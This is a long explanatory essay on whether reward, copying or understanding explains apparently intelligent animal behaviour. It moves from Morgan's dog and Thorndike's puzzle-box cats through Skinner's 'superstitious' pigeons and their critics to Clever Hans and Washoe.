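# Reward, copying or understanding: operant explanations of apparently intelligent animal behaviour

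## How chance and reward can build a skill: cats in puzzle boxes

Operant conditioning is learning in which an action becomes more or less frequent because of what follows it. Psychologists use it to explain many animal acts that look intelligent. In these explanations, the animal first did something by chance and repeated it because it was rewarded, without needing to know why it worked. Psychologists have argued about such explanations since the 1890s, and one of the earliest cases concerns a dog and a garden gate.

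Tony was a fox terrier belonging to Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British founder of comparative psychology, the study of animal minds alongside human ones. When Tony wanted to go out into the road, he put his head under the latch of an iron gate, lifted it, and waited for the gate to swing open. A visitor who saw only this would probably conclude that the dog had worked out what kept the gate shut. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reprints a passage in which Morgan imagined the reasoning such a visitor might attribute to Tony. It begins with the dog wondering why the gate stays shut and answering that the latch holds it.

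Morgan gave a different account in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* because he had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate and pushed his head out between the railings, gazing at the road for three or four minutes at a time. He paid the gate no special attention. Then he happened to put his head out under the latch and lifted it. He pulled back and had started looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open, and he bolted. From then on Morgan waited for the dog to lift the latch instead of opening the gate for him. Tony gradually put his head through the wrong gaps less often, but he took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right one. Morgan suspected that learning was slow because, for the dog, gazing at the road had so little to do with getting onto it.

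Three explanations could apply here, as in most of the cases researchers have disputed since. The first is reward history, meaning that Tony lifted the latch because lifting it had let him out before. The second is copying, which was possible because Tony had had many chances to see his master open the gate. The third is causal understanding, which means knowing enough about why an action works to act correctly when the relevant conditions change. These explanations can also combine. For example, an animal might copy an action and then keep doing it because it is rewarded.

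Morgan tried changing the conditions for the dog Tony, using a rubber ball. He threw it into a corner where two walls met, so that it always bounced to the left, and within four days Tony had learned to cut across and meet it. On the fifth day Morgan bounced it off the other wall. Tony ran left as usual and searched for eleven minutes without finding the ball. He later learned the short cut to the right, but when the ball went left again, he was confused again. He never connected the direction of the throw with the direction of the bounce.

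Morgan chose between explanations using a rule, still disputed, that psychologists now call Morgan's canon. It says that nobody should credit an animal's act to a higher mental process if a process lower in the scale of evolution and development can fairly account for it. He worded it in several ways over his life, according to the essay *Morgan's Canon*. In his use, a "lower" process could still be intelligent. He called Tony's trick "typically intelligent" because the dog had profited from experience, and denied only that Tony had formed a general idea of a means to an end, which is what he meant by reason. The word "fairly" also mattered to him. He could explain the latch trick by experience because he knew what that experience had been.

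### The boxes and the clock

Observations of one dog by one owner are weak evidence, however careful the owner. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, wanted results that anyone could check with a clock. In *Animal intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) reprinted the experiments he had written up at twenty-three, along with scornful criticism of people who collected animal stories. He mainly criticised the naturalist George Romanes, who had about half a dozen reports of cats opening doors by the thumb latch and concluded that the cats had reasoned, "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?"

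Thorndike shut hungry cats, one at a time, in slatted boxes roughly 20 inches long, 15 broad and 12 high, with food in sight outside. Each box opened by a different act. In box A the cat had to pull a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor. Box C had a wooden button that turned on a nail, box I had a lever, and box K had two bolts and a bar, requiring three separate acts. Box G had a thumb latch, to match Romanes's stories. In most of the boxes, a weight pulled the door open as soon as the cat freed the bolt. Thorndike timed each cat from the start of the trial to the successful act, fed it when it got out, and put it back in. If a cat failed for long enough, he took it out without feeding it.

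Nearly all the cats began by squeezing at every gap, biting the bars and clawing at whatever they could reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a pause, until a paw caught the loop by chance. Over repeated trials, they dropped the useless movements. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60. From the fifth trial to the fifteenth it took between 10 and 30 seconds, and over the last nine of its 24 trials it never took more than 10. Every cat that had a proper chance at boxes A, C, D, E and I learned to get out. The thumb latch was harder, and five of eight cats never mastered it.

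Thorndike took the pattern of these times as evidence against reasoning. A cat that understood what the loop did should pull it at once on every later trial, so its times should drop suddenly and stay low. He found no such drop in any of the complicated boxes. Cat 12 got out in 30 seconds on its second trial but needed 90 on its third. Cat 1 is an even better example, because it escaped from the thumb-latch box six times, once within 50 seconds, and finally failed to escape in a full hour. If it had ever worked out what to do, it is hard to see why it could not work it out again.

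The relapses are a stronger argument against understanding than the gradual decline in escape times, because escape time depends on both finding the right act and performing it skilfully. A cat that understood what the loop did might still need practice to hook it quickly, and that alone would make its times fall gradually. A sudden drop doesn't prove understanding either. Thorndike conceded that where the act was simple, as with the lever in box I, a single success could establish it without any inference.

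Thorndike's argument against Romanes was stronger. Three of eight cats had learned to open a thumb latch by scrambling at it. A few cats in a thousand might well learn to open a stable door the same way, and owners write to naturalists about those few.

### Watching another cat

Thorndike also tested whether cats could learn by copying. He divided box D with a wire screen and put an untrained cat on one side. On the other, a trained cat repeatedly pulled the string, walked out and ate its fish. Then he put the watcher alone in the trained cat's compartment. Cat 5 definitely saw the trick 33 times, and possibly 68 times more, but failed every test. Cat 7 definitely saw it 43 times. It got out in two early tests but failed all the later ones, one of which lasted half an hour. If the cats had learned by watching, they should have escaped quickly, and faster as they saw more. Cat 3 did speed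 up, from three and a half minutes to eight seconds, but Thorndike had given it several trials in a row, so it was getting ordinary practice.

Dogs did no better. Even guiding the animal's own limb failed. Thorndike pressed the thumb latch with cat 2's paw 141 times, but in its final test the cat spent twenty minutes in the box without getting out.

These numbers are small, and a cat may not learn well from behind a screen. Three of the four professional trainers who answered Thorndike's question thought that a dog could pick up begging from another dog, at least in some circumstances. He set their replies aside as opinion. He also left open whether monkeys and apes might copy even though cats did not, so his result should not be generalised to all animals.

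### What the cats could see

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, known for his experiments with chimpanzees, objected to the design of the puzzle boxes. He argued that an animal can see how the parts of a problem fit together only if the parts are in view, and the boxes hid the link between the loop and the bolt. A person who couldn't see the mechanism would also have to fumble for a way out.

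The objection fits some boxes better than others. In box B1 the string ran outside, where the cat could neither see nor reach it. Box Z had no mechanism to see, because Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself. (The cats learned this as well, and over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with a flick of the tongue.) But in box D the string crossed the top of the box within reach, and in box C the cat could get its paws on the button that held the door. Thorndike reported the same scramble in both. His experiments are good evidence that chance and reward are enough to build such a skill, but weaker evidence about what a calm cat with a clear view could work out.

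### Reinforcement and what grew from it

Thorndike summarized his results as the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more strongly connected to that situation and more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. To avoid guessing about feelings, he defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Because learning also depended on timing, he expected a cat to learn quickly if the door opened one second after the cat turned the button, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

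Later psychologists, above all B. F. Skinner, developed this into the study of operant conditioning. They used the word "reinforcement" for an outcome, such as food, that makes the action before it more likely. Extinction is the decline of a learned action that no longer brings a reward. Something close to extinction happened to cat 1 in the thumb-latch box. The cat escaped a few times by luck, but it struggled for so long without reward that it eventually stopped trying.

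In shaping, a trainer first rewards a rough approximation to the desired act, then only closer ones. Without such selective reward, a habit can stay crude. One of Morgan's students described a staghound that opened a yard door by scratching all over it until a paw happened to strike the latch. After about three years, it had got no better at this. Scratching all over the door worked, so nothing pushed the dog towards scratching in one place.

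Thorndike thought that an animal that learns in this way knows very little. In his view, the reward stamped in a link between the situation and the movement, and the cat did not connect the movement with its result. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, reviews experiments that count against this view. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with a mild poison. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food and kept up the other, so they must have learned which action brought which food. This is more than blind habit, but it falls short of causal understanding, because a rat can know that the lever brings sugar water without knowing how.

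Explaining longer skills requires two more ideas. Chaining is learning a sequence in which each action produces the situation that prompts the next. Conditioned reinforcement is the reward value that a neutral sight or sound gains because food has followed it. A dog that has often heard a click just before a treat will work for the click alone.

Conditioned reinforcement can also lead an animal to choose an option that brings no food, which is evidence that it is real. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, describe an experiment by Patricia Cronin in which pigeons chose between a red and a green light. Pecking red brought a yellow light, then a blue one, then food. Pecking green brought blue, then yellow, then nothing. The pigeons pecked green about 90 per cent of the time. Blue had become rewarding because it came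 just before food, and pecking green produced it at once.

### A learning rule in three lines

Whether these processes could build a long skill in a realistic time is partly a matter of arithmetic, and Enquist and colleagues set out to do it. In their model an animal in situation S performs action B and finds itself in a new situation, S′. It keeps two kinds of running estimate, one for actions and one for situations, and adjusts both after each experience:

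Δv(S→B) = α₁ × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α₂ × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v(S→B) is the estimated value of doing B in situation S, and w(S) is the conditioned reinforcement value of S itself. The inborn value of the new situation is u(S′), which is high for eating and negative for injury, and w(S′) is the conditioned value that situation has already gained. Δ means "the change in". The learning rates α₁ and α₂ are small positive numbers that set how much one experience changes each estimate. In both lines the bracket is the difference between what the animal got and what it had estimated, and learning stops when that difference reaches zero.

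Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, gives the example of a dog that learns to offer its paw. The command "shake" is S, lifting the paw is B, and the food is S′. The first update makes the dog more likely to lift its paw at the command. The second makes the command itself rewarding, so the dog can then learn other actions whose only result is hearing the command.

A third line gives the probability that the animal chooses B in situation S:

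Pr(S→B) = e^(β × v(S→B)) ÷ Σ e^(β × v(S→B′))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and Σ means a sum over every action B′ open to the animal, including B. β sets how strongly the animal favours actions that have been rewarded. When β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. In between, it mostly does what has worked and sometimes tries something else.

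Suppose there are ten actions, all with estimates of zero, so each has a 10 per cent chance. Food is worth 1, α₁ is 0.1 and β is 5. One rewarded try raises the estimate for the correct action to 0.1 and its probability to about 15 per cent. If the other estimates stay at zero, the probability reaches about 60 per cent after seven rewarded tries and about 90 per cent after twenty, so the animal learns the correct action gradually, without a moment of insight.

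The same pair of updates had already appeared in machine-learning research, and the model simplifies whatever happens in a brain. Some researchers reject the idea that an association is a strengthened connection. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, argues that it is a measurable fact about how events are spread in time, which the animal perceives. If he is right, the estimates might still predict what an animal does but misdescribe how it learns.

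### Three steps, ten actions

An animal may instead need three actions to reach the food. If it has ten possible actions at each step, only one of them correct, and any mistake sends it back to the beginning, an animal choosing at random gets all three right with a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. It therefore needs about 1,000 tries on average to reach the food once. With a fourth step it needs about 10,000. Until it reaches the food, reward cannot make the correct actions more likely than the others.

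An animal that learns the last step first needs about 30 tries in total instead of 1,000. When it starts one action away from the food, it needs about ten tries to hit on the right action. The food then raises the estimate for that action and gives conditioned value to the situation in which the animal started. When the animal next starts two actions away, reaching that situation is itself a reward, so it no longer has to find the food by luck. Learning this step takes about ten more tries, and learning the first step of the sequence takes another ten.

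Suppose an animal has *m* possible actions at each of *l* steps and needs *a* rewarded repetitions to learn each action. The learning time is roughly *a* × *m*ˡ if it always starts from the beginning, and roughly *a* × *l* × *m* if it always starts at the last step it has not yet learned. The figures of 1,000 and 30 assume that a single reward fixes an action (*a* = 1). That is generous, since cat 12 needed about twenty trials for one loop. With twenty rewards per step, the totals become 20,000 and 600, and the ratio between them stays the same.

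The calculation also assumes that the animal can tell the situations apart, which Cronin's pigeons could not do when the same coloured light appeared at two points. It assumes a short list of actions too, but young chimpanzees learning to crack nuts with stones try about 40 behaviours, which allow around 100 million five-step sequences. Inborn tendencies can shorten the list, and halving it cuts the number of three-step sequences to an eighth.

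Learning is also easier when mistakes set the animal back less. Enquist and colleagues simulated the nut-cracking sequence with a learner that usually kept its place after an error and occasionally got an open nut from its mother. It became proficient in about 1,500 attempts. The skill seemed to emerge rather suddenly, over about 100 attempts, although the estimates behind it had been rising all along. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting the shape of a learning curve. The simulation shows only that chimpanzees could learn to crack nuts this way.

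Most of this reduction in tries, though, depends on the animal sometimes starting partway through the sequence. Thirty tries is the best case, which a trainer arranges by teaching the last step first. If the animal starts at a random point each time, the learning time grows with the square of the sequence's length, which for three steps still means tens of tries. In the wild, the animal needs some other way to start partway through. Black rats that strip pine cones for their seeds are an example. In experiments by the zoologists Ran Aisner and Joseph Terkel, rats given closed cones had not learned the technique after three months. Some learned when given partly opened cones. Only young rats raised by a skilled mother or foster mother learned it consistently. They may have learned something by watching her, but they also stole her half-stripped cones and carried them off to work on.

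## Pigeons fed by a clock: actions learned although they do nothing

In most of Thorndike's boxes, the act the cat learned did open the door. But his law of effect implies that a reward strengthens whatever the animal did just before it, so an animal should sometimes learn an act that does nothing. Psychologists call this superstitious behaviour, meaning an action an animal keeps up as if it produced a reward that would have come anyway. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described how he had apparently produced it using only a hungry bird, a food hopper and a clock.

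Skinner kept each pigeon at 75 per cent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A food hopper swung into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of his eight pigeons came to repeat an act so distinctly that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side like a pendulum. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these acts had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

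Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. A hungry pigeon is always doing something, so the food always arrives during some movement and makes that movement more frequent. The next delivery is then more likely to come during the same movement and strengthen it again. If a bird spends a tenth of its time turning, the chance that food arrives during a turn is one in ten. If one coincidence doubles the time it spends turning, the chance at the next delivery is one in five, and a second coincidence would raise it further. Other movements become rarer because the bird has less time for them. Since different accidents start the process in different birds, the birds should end up with different habits.

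The interval matters because the next coincidence must come before the habit fades. Skinner found that 15 seconds was very effective and one minute much less so. His birds typically repeated their act five or six times in 15 seconds, so even when food followed one repetition, four or five went unrewarded. At the same pace, a bird fed once a minute would repeat the act 20 to 24 times for at most one reward, so the habit would be far more exposed to extinction. Skinner also noted that a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied with time after a meal. Two seconds after the hopper withdraws, the bird is nearly always still beside it, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage. Food delivered at short intervals therefore tends to arrive when the bird is doing similar things.

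Once a habit was strong, less frequent feeding could maintain it. One bird, fed once a minute, began with a sharp movement of the head to the left, which grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he restarted the clock. But after he extinguished it a second time and restarted the clock, the bird took to walking about the cage instead, as one would expect if chance determines which act is learned.

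Skinner never changed his mind. He wrote in his later book *Upon Further Reflection* that he had often repeated the experiment as a lecture demonstration, and that a pigeon fed every twenty seconds would soon show "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography". By topography he meant the form of the movement. His explanation depends heavily on this form being unpredictable, because if most pigeons do much the same thing when a clock feeds them, there is little for accident to explain. Skinner called the conditioning process "usually obvious" in his 1948 paper, but the paper gives no record of what each bird was doing when its first meals arrived.

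### What the birds did, second by second

More than twenty years later, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) published such a record in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They fed four pigeons every 12 seconds, or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, again regardless of what the birds did. The birds had dozens of daily sessions of 64 meals each. Virginia Simmelhag watched them and pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of act, which let the researchers plot how often each act occurred in each second after a meal.

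The birds' behaviour settled into two parts. Soon after eating, they did things that had little to do with the feeder, such as turning in quarter circles, flapping their wings or stretching their beaks to the ceiling. These interim activities, as Staddon and Simmelhag called them, varied from bird to bird. On the 12-second schedule, a different act, which they called the terminal response, took over six to eight seconds after the meal and usually continued until the next one. In all four birds, the terminal response eventually became pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

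The timing of the pecking tracked the chance of food quite closely. The irregular schedule included intervals of up to 13 seconds and one of 21 seconds, but none in between, so a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would get no food until 21 seconds had passed. At around 13 seconds, one pigeon pecked less and briefly went back to turning in circles.

How the pecking began is harder to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than on anything else. Food also followed this act more often than any other, so accidental reinforcement should have kept strengthening it. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird that had not pecked in any earlier session switched between its seventh and eighth sessions. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result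 a direct contradiction of Skinner's account, which seems right for the pecking.

Staddon and Simmelhag compared the pecking to Pavlov's conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal for food much as it responds to food. Pigeons peck at food, and here the signal was the time since the last meal. They also cited an experiment in which a key lit up shortly before each meal. The pigeons pecked the key even though every peck turned off the light and cancelled the meal. Reward is unlikely to have maintained an act that prevented it. But Staddon and Simmelhag did not think conditioning of this kind could explain every case, partly because other laboratories had seen pigeons keep up acts other than pecking for long periods.

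They suspected that Skinner sometimes watched interim activities, which early in training can be more striking than the terminal response. This would explain some of the variety in his birds' behaviour, but not the hopping pigeon, which began to hop 10 to 20 seconds after a meal and continued until the next one, as a terminal response does.

### Trying to make accidents happen

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, reported nine experiments designed to settle the disagreement. They used a much larger chamber, about 80 centimetres square, to see where the birds were heading. In the first experiment a clock fed four pigeons every 15 seconds. All four behaved almost identically. After a meal they often circled away from the feeder. Then they returned to the feeder wall and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks, scratched with their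 feet and bumped the wall with their breasts. This began within the first two sessions. None pecked the wall.

Most of the movements Skinner listed, including the turning and the pendulum swing, appear as parts of one shared pattern. Timberlake and Lucas thought he had focused on whichever movement increased most in each bird and so missed what the birds had in common. The small cage may also have made it harder for him to notice that the birds directed much of their activity at one wall.

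A shared pattern doesn't rule out accidental reinforcement, because pigeons might all tend to be doing the same thing when the food arrives. To test this, Timberlake and Lucas trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles by rewarding those acts, then switched all four to food delivered by the clock, whatever they did. Food was very likely to arrive during each bird's trained habit, so the accidental reinforcement Skinner proposed had a good chance of maintaining it. The habits declined rapidly, and the usual behaviour at the wall replaced them. The observer did not know which bird had learned which act.

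They also repeated Skinner's test of stopping the food and starting it again. After 12 days without food in the chamber, four birds stood almost motionless throughout the session. When the clock-timed food resumed, they went back to their earlier behaviour at the wall. Skinner had reported a new act after extinction, but in only one bird.

Next the researchers made the food depend on what the birds did. In one experiment, a bird got food at once if it stayed close to the feeder for three seconds. If accidental rewards had been maintaining the behaviour, reliable ones should have increased it considerably, but the researchers found no consistent change when they kept the number of meals constant. In another experiment they reversed the rule, so that a bird lost its meal if it was near the feeder after the first three seconds. All four pigeons still developed the stepping and bobbing at the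 wall, and one persisted despite losing meals. The other three gradually did less of it and instead stood to one side or circled, which pigeons had also done when the clock fed them.

These results count against Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation as well as Skinner's. If the birds were treating the passage of time as they would treat grain, they should have pecked. Timberlake and Lucas got a little pecking in two ways. When they tried another breed, one of four birds pecked persistently. When they ran their usual breed for 50 sessions, two of four birds ended up pecking in about a fifth of the observations. They concluded that regular feeding brings out a wider range of food-seeking behaviour, and that pecking is often a minor part of it. To test this, they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor. Two of the four pigeons walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching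 the ground for seeds. The other two still spent time stepping and bobbing at a wall. The researchers could not fully explain this, but noted that young pigeons make similar movements when begging for food.

Each of these experiments used only four birds, so none is decisive alone, but the same behaviour kept appearing under very different conditions. Reward had some influence. Most of the birds that lost meals by standing near the feeder eventually moved away, and the birds trained to turn continued to walk about more than the others. The evidence suggests that consequences can adjust what a pigeon does while it waits for food, but it gives little support to the idea that a chance coincidence selects the act in the first place.

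### The cats that rubbed the pole

A well-known study of cats went wrong in a similar way. Guthrie and Horton (1938), in *Cats in a puzzle box*, filmed cats that had to push an upright pole to open a door and reach food. The cats gradually dropped most of their needless movements, and each came to push the pole in its own stereotyped way. This fitted Edwin Guthrie's theory that an animal in a familiar situation repeats the last thing it did there, and that reward matters mainly because it ends the situation before the animal can do anything else. On this view, each cat was repeating whatever movement had happened to open the door for it.

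The box had a transparent wall, however, so a cat could see the people watching it. Cats greet familiar people by rubbing their head or flank against them, and a cat that can't reach the person may rub something nearby. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard argued in *Dr. Guthrie and Felis domesticus* that Guthrie and Horton had mistaken this greeting for a learned trick. They found that cats rubbed a pole when a person was in view, even though they got no food for it, but not when nobody was there.

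Imada, Tsukahara and Imada (1987), in *An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats*, reached the same conclusion, although only one of their four cats often rubbed the rod, and it did so only when an observer was present. A second pawed at the rod but did most of its rubbing on the front of the cage. Both tended to move when the observer moved, keeping as close to her as they could. The other two sat in a rear corner and took little notice of her. *Effects of Human Presence and Voice on the Behaviour of Shelter Dogs*, which also covered cats, provides similar evidence from outside the puzzle box, as the cats rubbed and scratched the doors of their enclosures only when a person was there.

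The greeting explains the form of the movement better than it explains everything the cats learned. In Guthrie and Horton's box, unlike Skinner's cage, pushing the pole did produce the food. A cat might first have rubbed the pole because somebody was watching, then done so sooner on later trials because rubbing had produced food. This would be ordinary operant conditioning of an existing behaviour.

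Skinner and Guthrie had both explained a repeated act by supposing that it had once happened just before a reward. An animal is always doing something just before it is fed, so this explanation is always available and can be a guess made after the fact, like the reasoning Romanes attributed to cats at a latch. To support a reinforcement account, a researcher needs either a history of the habit, such as Morgan had for his dog, or a prediction that could fail. One such prediction, that the act most often followed by food will become the most frequent, failed for Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons.

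### Students and monkeys

Some evidence still supports accidental reinforcement, and one of the better examples comes from people. Koichi Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put twenty university students one at a time in a booth with three levers and a counter. Points appeared on the counter at times unrelated to what the student did. Many students developed a pattern of lever-pulling, but only a few kept one up for long.

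One student received a point when she had just climbed onto the table and touched the counter, and she began touching one thing after another around the booth. Later a point arrived as she jumped to the floor, and she switched to jumping. Then one arrived as she jumped and touched the ceiling with a slipper. She kept jumping at the ceiling until about 25 minutes into the session, when she stopped, perhaps from tiredness.

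This case is much closer to what Skinner described than most of the pigeon experiments. Ono recorded the coincidences as they happened, the act changed when the coincidences changed, and touching a ceiling with a slipper is not part of any inborn feeding behaviour. The student was alone, so she could not have copied it. But Ono had told the students that they might get points if they did something. She may have been testing one theory after another about how to earn them, which would make her behaviour a case of mistaken reasoning as much as accidental reinforcement, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

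In *Superstitious Learning of Abstract Order from Random Reinforcement*, Yuhao Jin and colleagues (2022) showed monkeys two pictures at a time and let them choose one. One set of pictures had a hidden order, and choosing the higher-ranked picture brought a reward. The monkeys learned this order. The other set had no order, and rewards came at random. The monkeys still chose among these pictures as though they were ranked, even in pairs they had not seen in training.

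Accidental reinforcement could produce such a ranking. If a picture happens to bring a few early rewards, the monkey chooses it more often and has less chance to discover that the others are just as good. The researchers tested this with Q-learning, a computer program with a learning rule much like that of Enquist and colleagues. When rewards were random, the program also developed a partly consistent ranking. The researchers then made the less frequently chosen pictures bring rewards more often, which penalised any fixed preference. The program no longer produced a consistent ranking, but the monkeys still did.

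Jin and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had inferred an order where none existed, and that this took more than linking pictures with rewards. The comparison shows that this program is too simple to account for the monkeys' choices, but a different associative model might do better, so the monkeys may not have made an inference. If Jin and colleagues are right, superstition isn't always a sign of simple learning, because an animal that looks for structure in the world can find some that isn't there.

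### When a false association pays

It may seem odd that evolution would leave animals so prone to such mistakes. Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko (2009), in *The Evolution of Superstitious and Superstition-like Behaviour*, argued that natural selection can favour them. Imagine an animal that hears a rustle in the grass. Sometimes a predator makes the sound, but usually the wind does. Hiding has a cost *c* every time, because the animal stops feeding. It brings a benefit *b* only when there really is a predator, which happens with probability *p*. On average, hiding pays when

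*p* × *b* > *c*

Suppose that an animal loses 1 unit by hiding and gains 100 by escaping a predator, and that one rustle in twenty comes from a predator. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always hides loses 100 units and gains 500. It is wrong 95 times but still does far better than an animal that never hides. With these values, hiding is worthwhile whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 per cent. Mistakes are therefore most common when the real association is fairly weak. If it is very strong, the animal is usually right, and if it is weak enough, responding isn't worthwhile.

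Foster and Kokko extended the argument to associations that are never true. Suppose the animal can't distinguish the rustle in the grass from a rustle in the trees, which never comes from a predator, so it has to hide from both or from neither. If the two sounds are equally common, it now loses 200 units by hiding from 200 rustles, but it still gains 500 by hiding from the five real predators. Selection would favour hiding from both, even though one of them never means danger.

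The model shows when such errors are worth making but not how an animal learns them, and it fits an inborn feeding routine as well as a habit learned by accident. Timberlake and Lucas gave a similar explanation for why their pigeons circled away from the feeder after each meal. The walk was useless in the chamber, which held no other food. But wild pigeons eat seeds that lie in patches, so a bird that has just found one seed will often find another a few steps away.

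## A horse that counted and a chimpanzee that signed

The cats that rubbed a pole were probably greeting the people watching them, whom the researchers had left out of their explanation. A similar oversight made a horse called Hans famous in Berlin in 1904. His owner, a retired mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent about four years teaching him much as one would teach a child, with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also seemed able to spell, tell the time and work out the date of the following Friday.

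Fraud seemed unlikely. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered other people when his owner was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate tricks and found none. One of them, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst published his report in German in 1907, and it appeared in English as Pfungst (1911), *Clever Hans*.

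### Questions nobody could answer

If Hans could calculate, he should have been able to answer a question even when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst therefore showed him number cards that no person could see. He mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the number, to rule out tiredness or stubbornness as the cause of any failures. In one series Hans's owner, von Osten, asked the questions. Hans tapped 14 when shown an 8 that von Osten had not seen, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew the number.

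To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Only Hans had heard both, and he usually got the sum wrong. When the two men told each other their numbers and repeated the question, Hans was nearly always right.

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner. To find out whether he needed to see it, Pfungst fitted him with large blinkers and asked for numbers that the questioner knew. Hans strained to see the questioner, so Pfungst counted separately the trials in which Hans might have succeeded.

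| Test | Condition | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Number cards | Questioner knew the number | 42 | 98% |
| Number cards | Questioner did not know it | 49 | 8% |
| Addition | Questioners knew both numbers | 31 | 94% |
| Addition | Each knew only one number | 31 | 10% |
| Large blinkers | Hans saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Large blinkers | Hans did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |
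| Large blinkers | Uncertain | 11 | 18% |

When Hans wore an earlier, smaller pair of blinkers, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had peered round the edge. Hans got 72 per cent of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it look as though Hans did not need to see anyone to answer correctly.

### The movement that stopped the tapping

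Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. To check which moved first, one observer timed the head while another timed the hoof. When Pfungst asked the questions, his head moved first in nearly every trial. Von Osten's movements were harder to see and the timings less consistent, but with practice the observers found that his head usually moved first too.

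Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until Hans had tapped 20 times. He asked for three plus four and got 14 in the same way. If he stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping without being asked anything. When Pfungst leaned further forward halfway through a count, Hans sped up in 31 of 34 trials. Von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers, which would explain why Hans tapped faster for them. Admirers had been impressed by the faster tapping because it looked as if Hans wanted to get through a long job.

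This experiment makes the explanation convincing because Pfungst could produce right answers, wrong answers and answers to questions he had not asked by controlling the movement. The earlier trials with unknown answers had shown only that Hans depended on people, and the trials with blinkers had shown only that he depended on seeing them.

Pfungst also took the horse's place in a laboratory, where 25 people stood beside him one at a time and concentrated on a number. He tapped with his hand and stopped when he thought he saw a signal. All but two made the same kind of involuntary head movement, usually of a millimetre or less, and none of them worked out what he was watching for. Pfungst had also signalled to Hans without knowing it, and he noticed his own head movement only after he had seen von Osten's. An honest questioner's assurance that he gave no sign was therefore very weak evidence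 that he gave none.

### How carrots could train him

Ordinary reward could have produced all this without anyone intending it. Pfungst suggested that von Osten set out, for example, three wooden pins, told Hans to count them and bent down to watch. At the third tap von Osten straightened up, pleased or relieved. The movement sometimes startled the horse into stopping, and when it did, Hans got a carrot. The number of pins and the words changed from lesson to lesson, but the movement always came when stopping would bring food. Hans could therefore learn to stop at the movement without learning anything about numbers.

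As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and moved less, and the horse came to respond to smaller and smaller signals. This resembles shaping, except that von Osten didn't know what he was training. Nobody recorded the early lessons, so this history is a reconstruction and weaker evidence than the tests. However, von Osten's movements became larger again after sessions that disrupted the horse's performance, such as those with blinkers, which supports the reconstruction.

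Pfungst also had reasons to think von Osten was not deliberately signalling to Hans. Von Osten turned down large sums to put the horse on the stage, and he could not make Hans perform reliably even when he badly wanted to. Before one large audience, he needed four attempts to get Hans to tap to 20, and each time Pfungst saw von Osten raise his head too early.

A researcher can prevent this kind of mistake with a blind test, in which the people near the animal do not know which response is correct. A horse's failure on the test doesn't prove that horses can't learn to count. Hans had little reason to learn, because he had been getting his carrots by watching people.

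### A chimpanzee's sentences

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching a young chimpanzee called Washoe signs from American Sign Language, because apes cannot produce many of the sounds of speech. One of her phrases became famous. According to Roger Fouts, who worked with her, she signed "water" and then "bird" when someone asked her what a swan was, and so seemed to have invented a name for it. But Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, pointed out that she might have just named the water and then the bird. Ruling this out would require knowing whether she regularly put describing words before nouns, and the Gardners had hardly ever reported the order of her signs.

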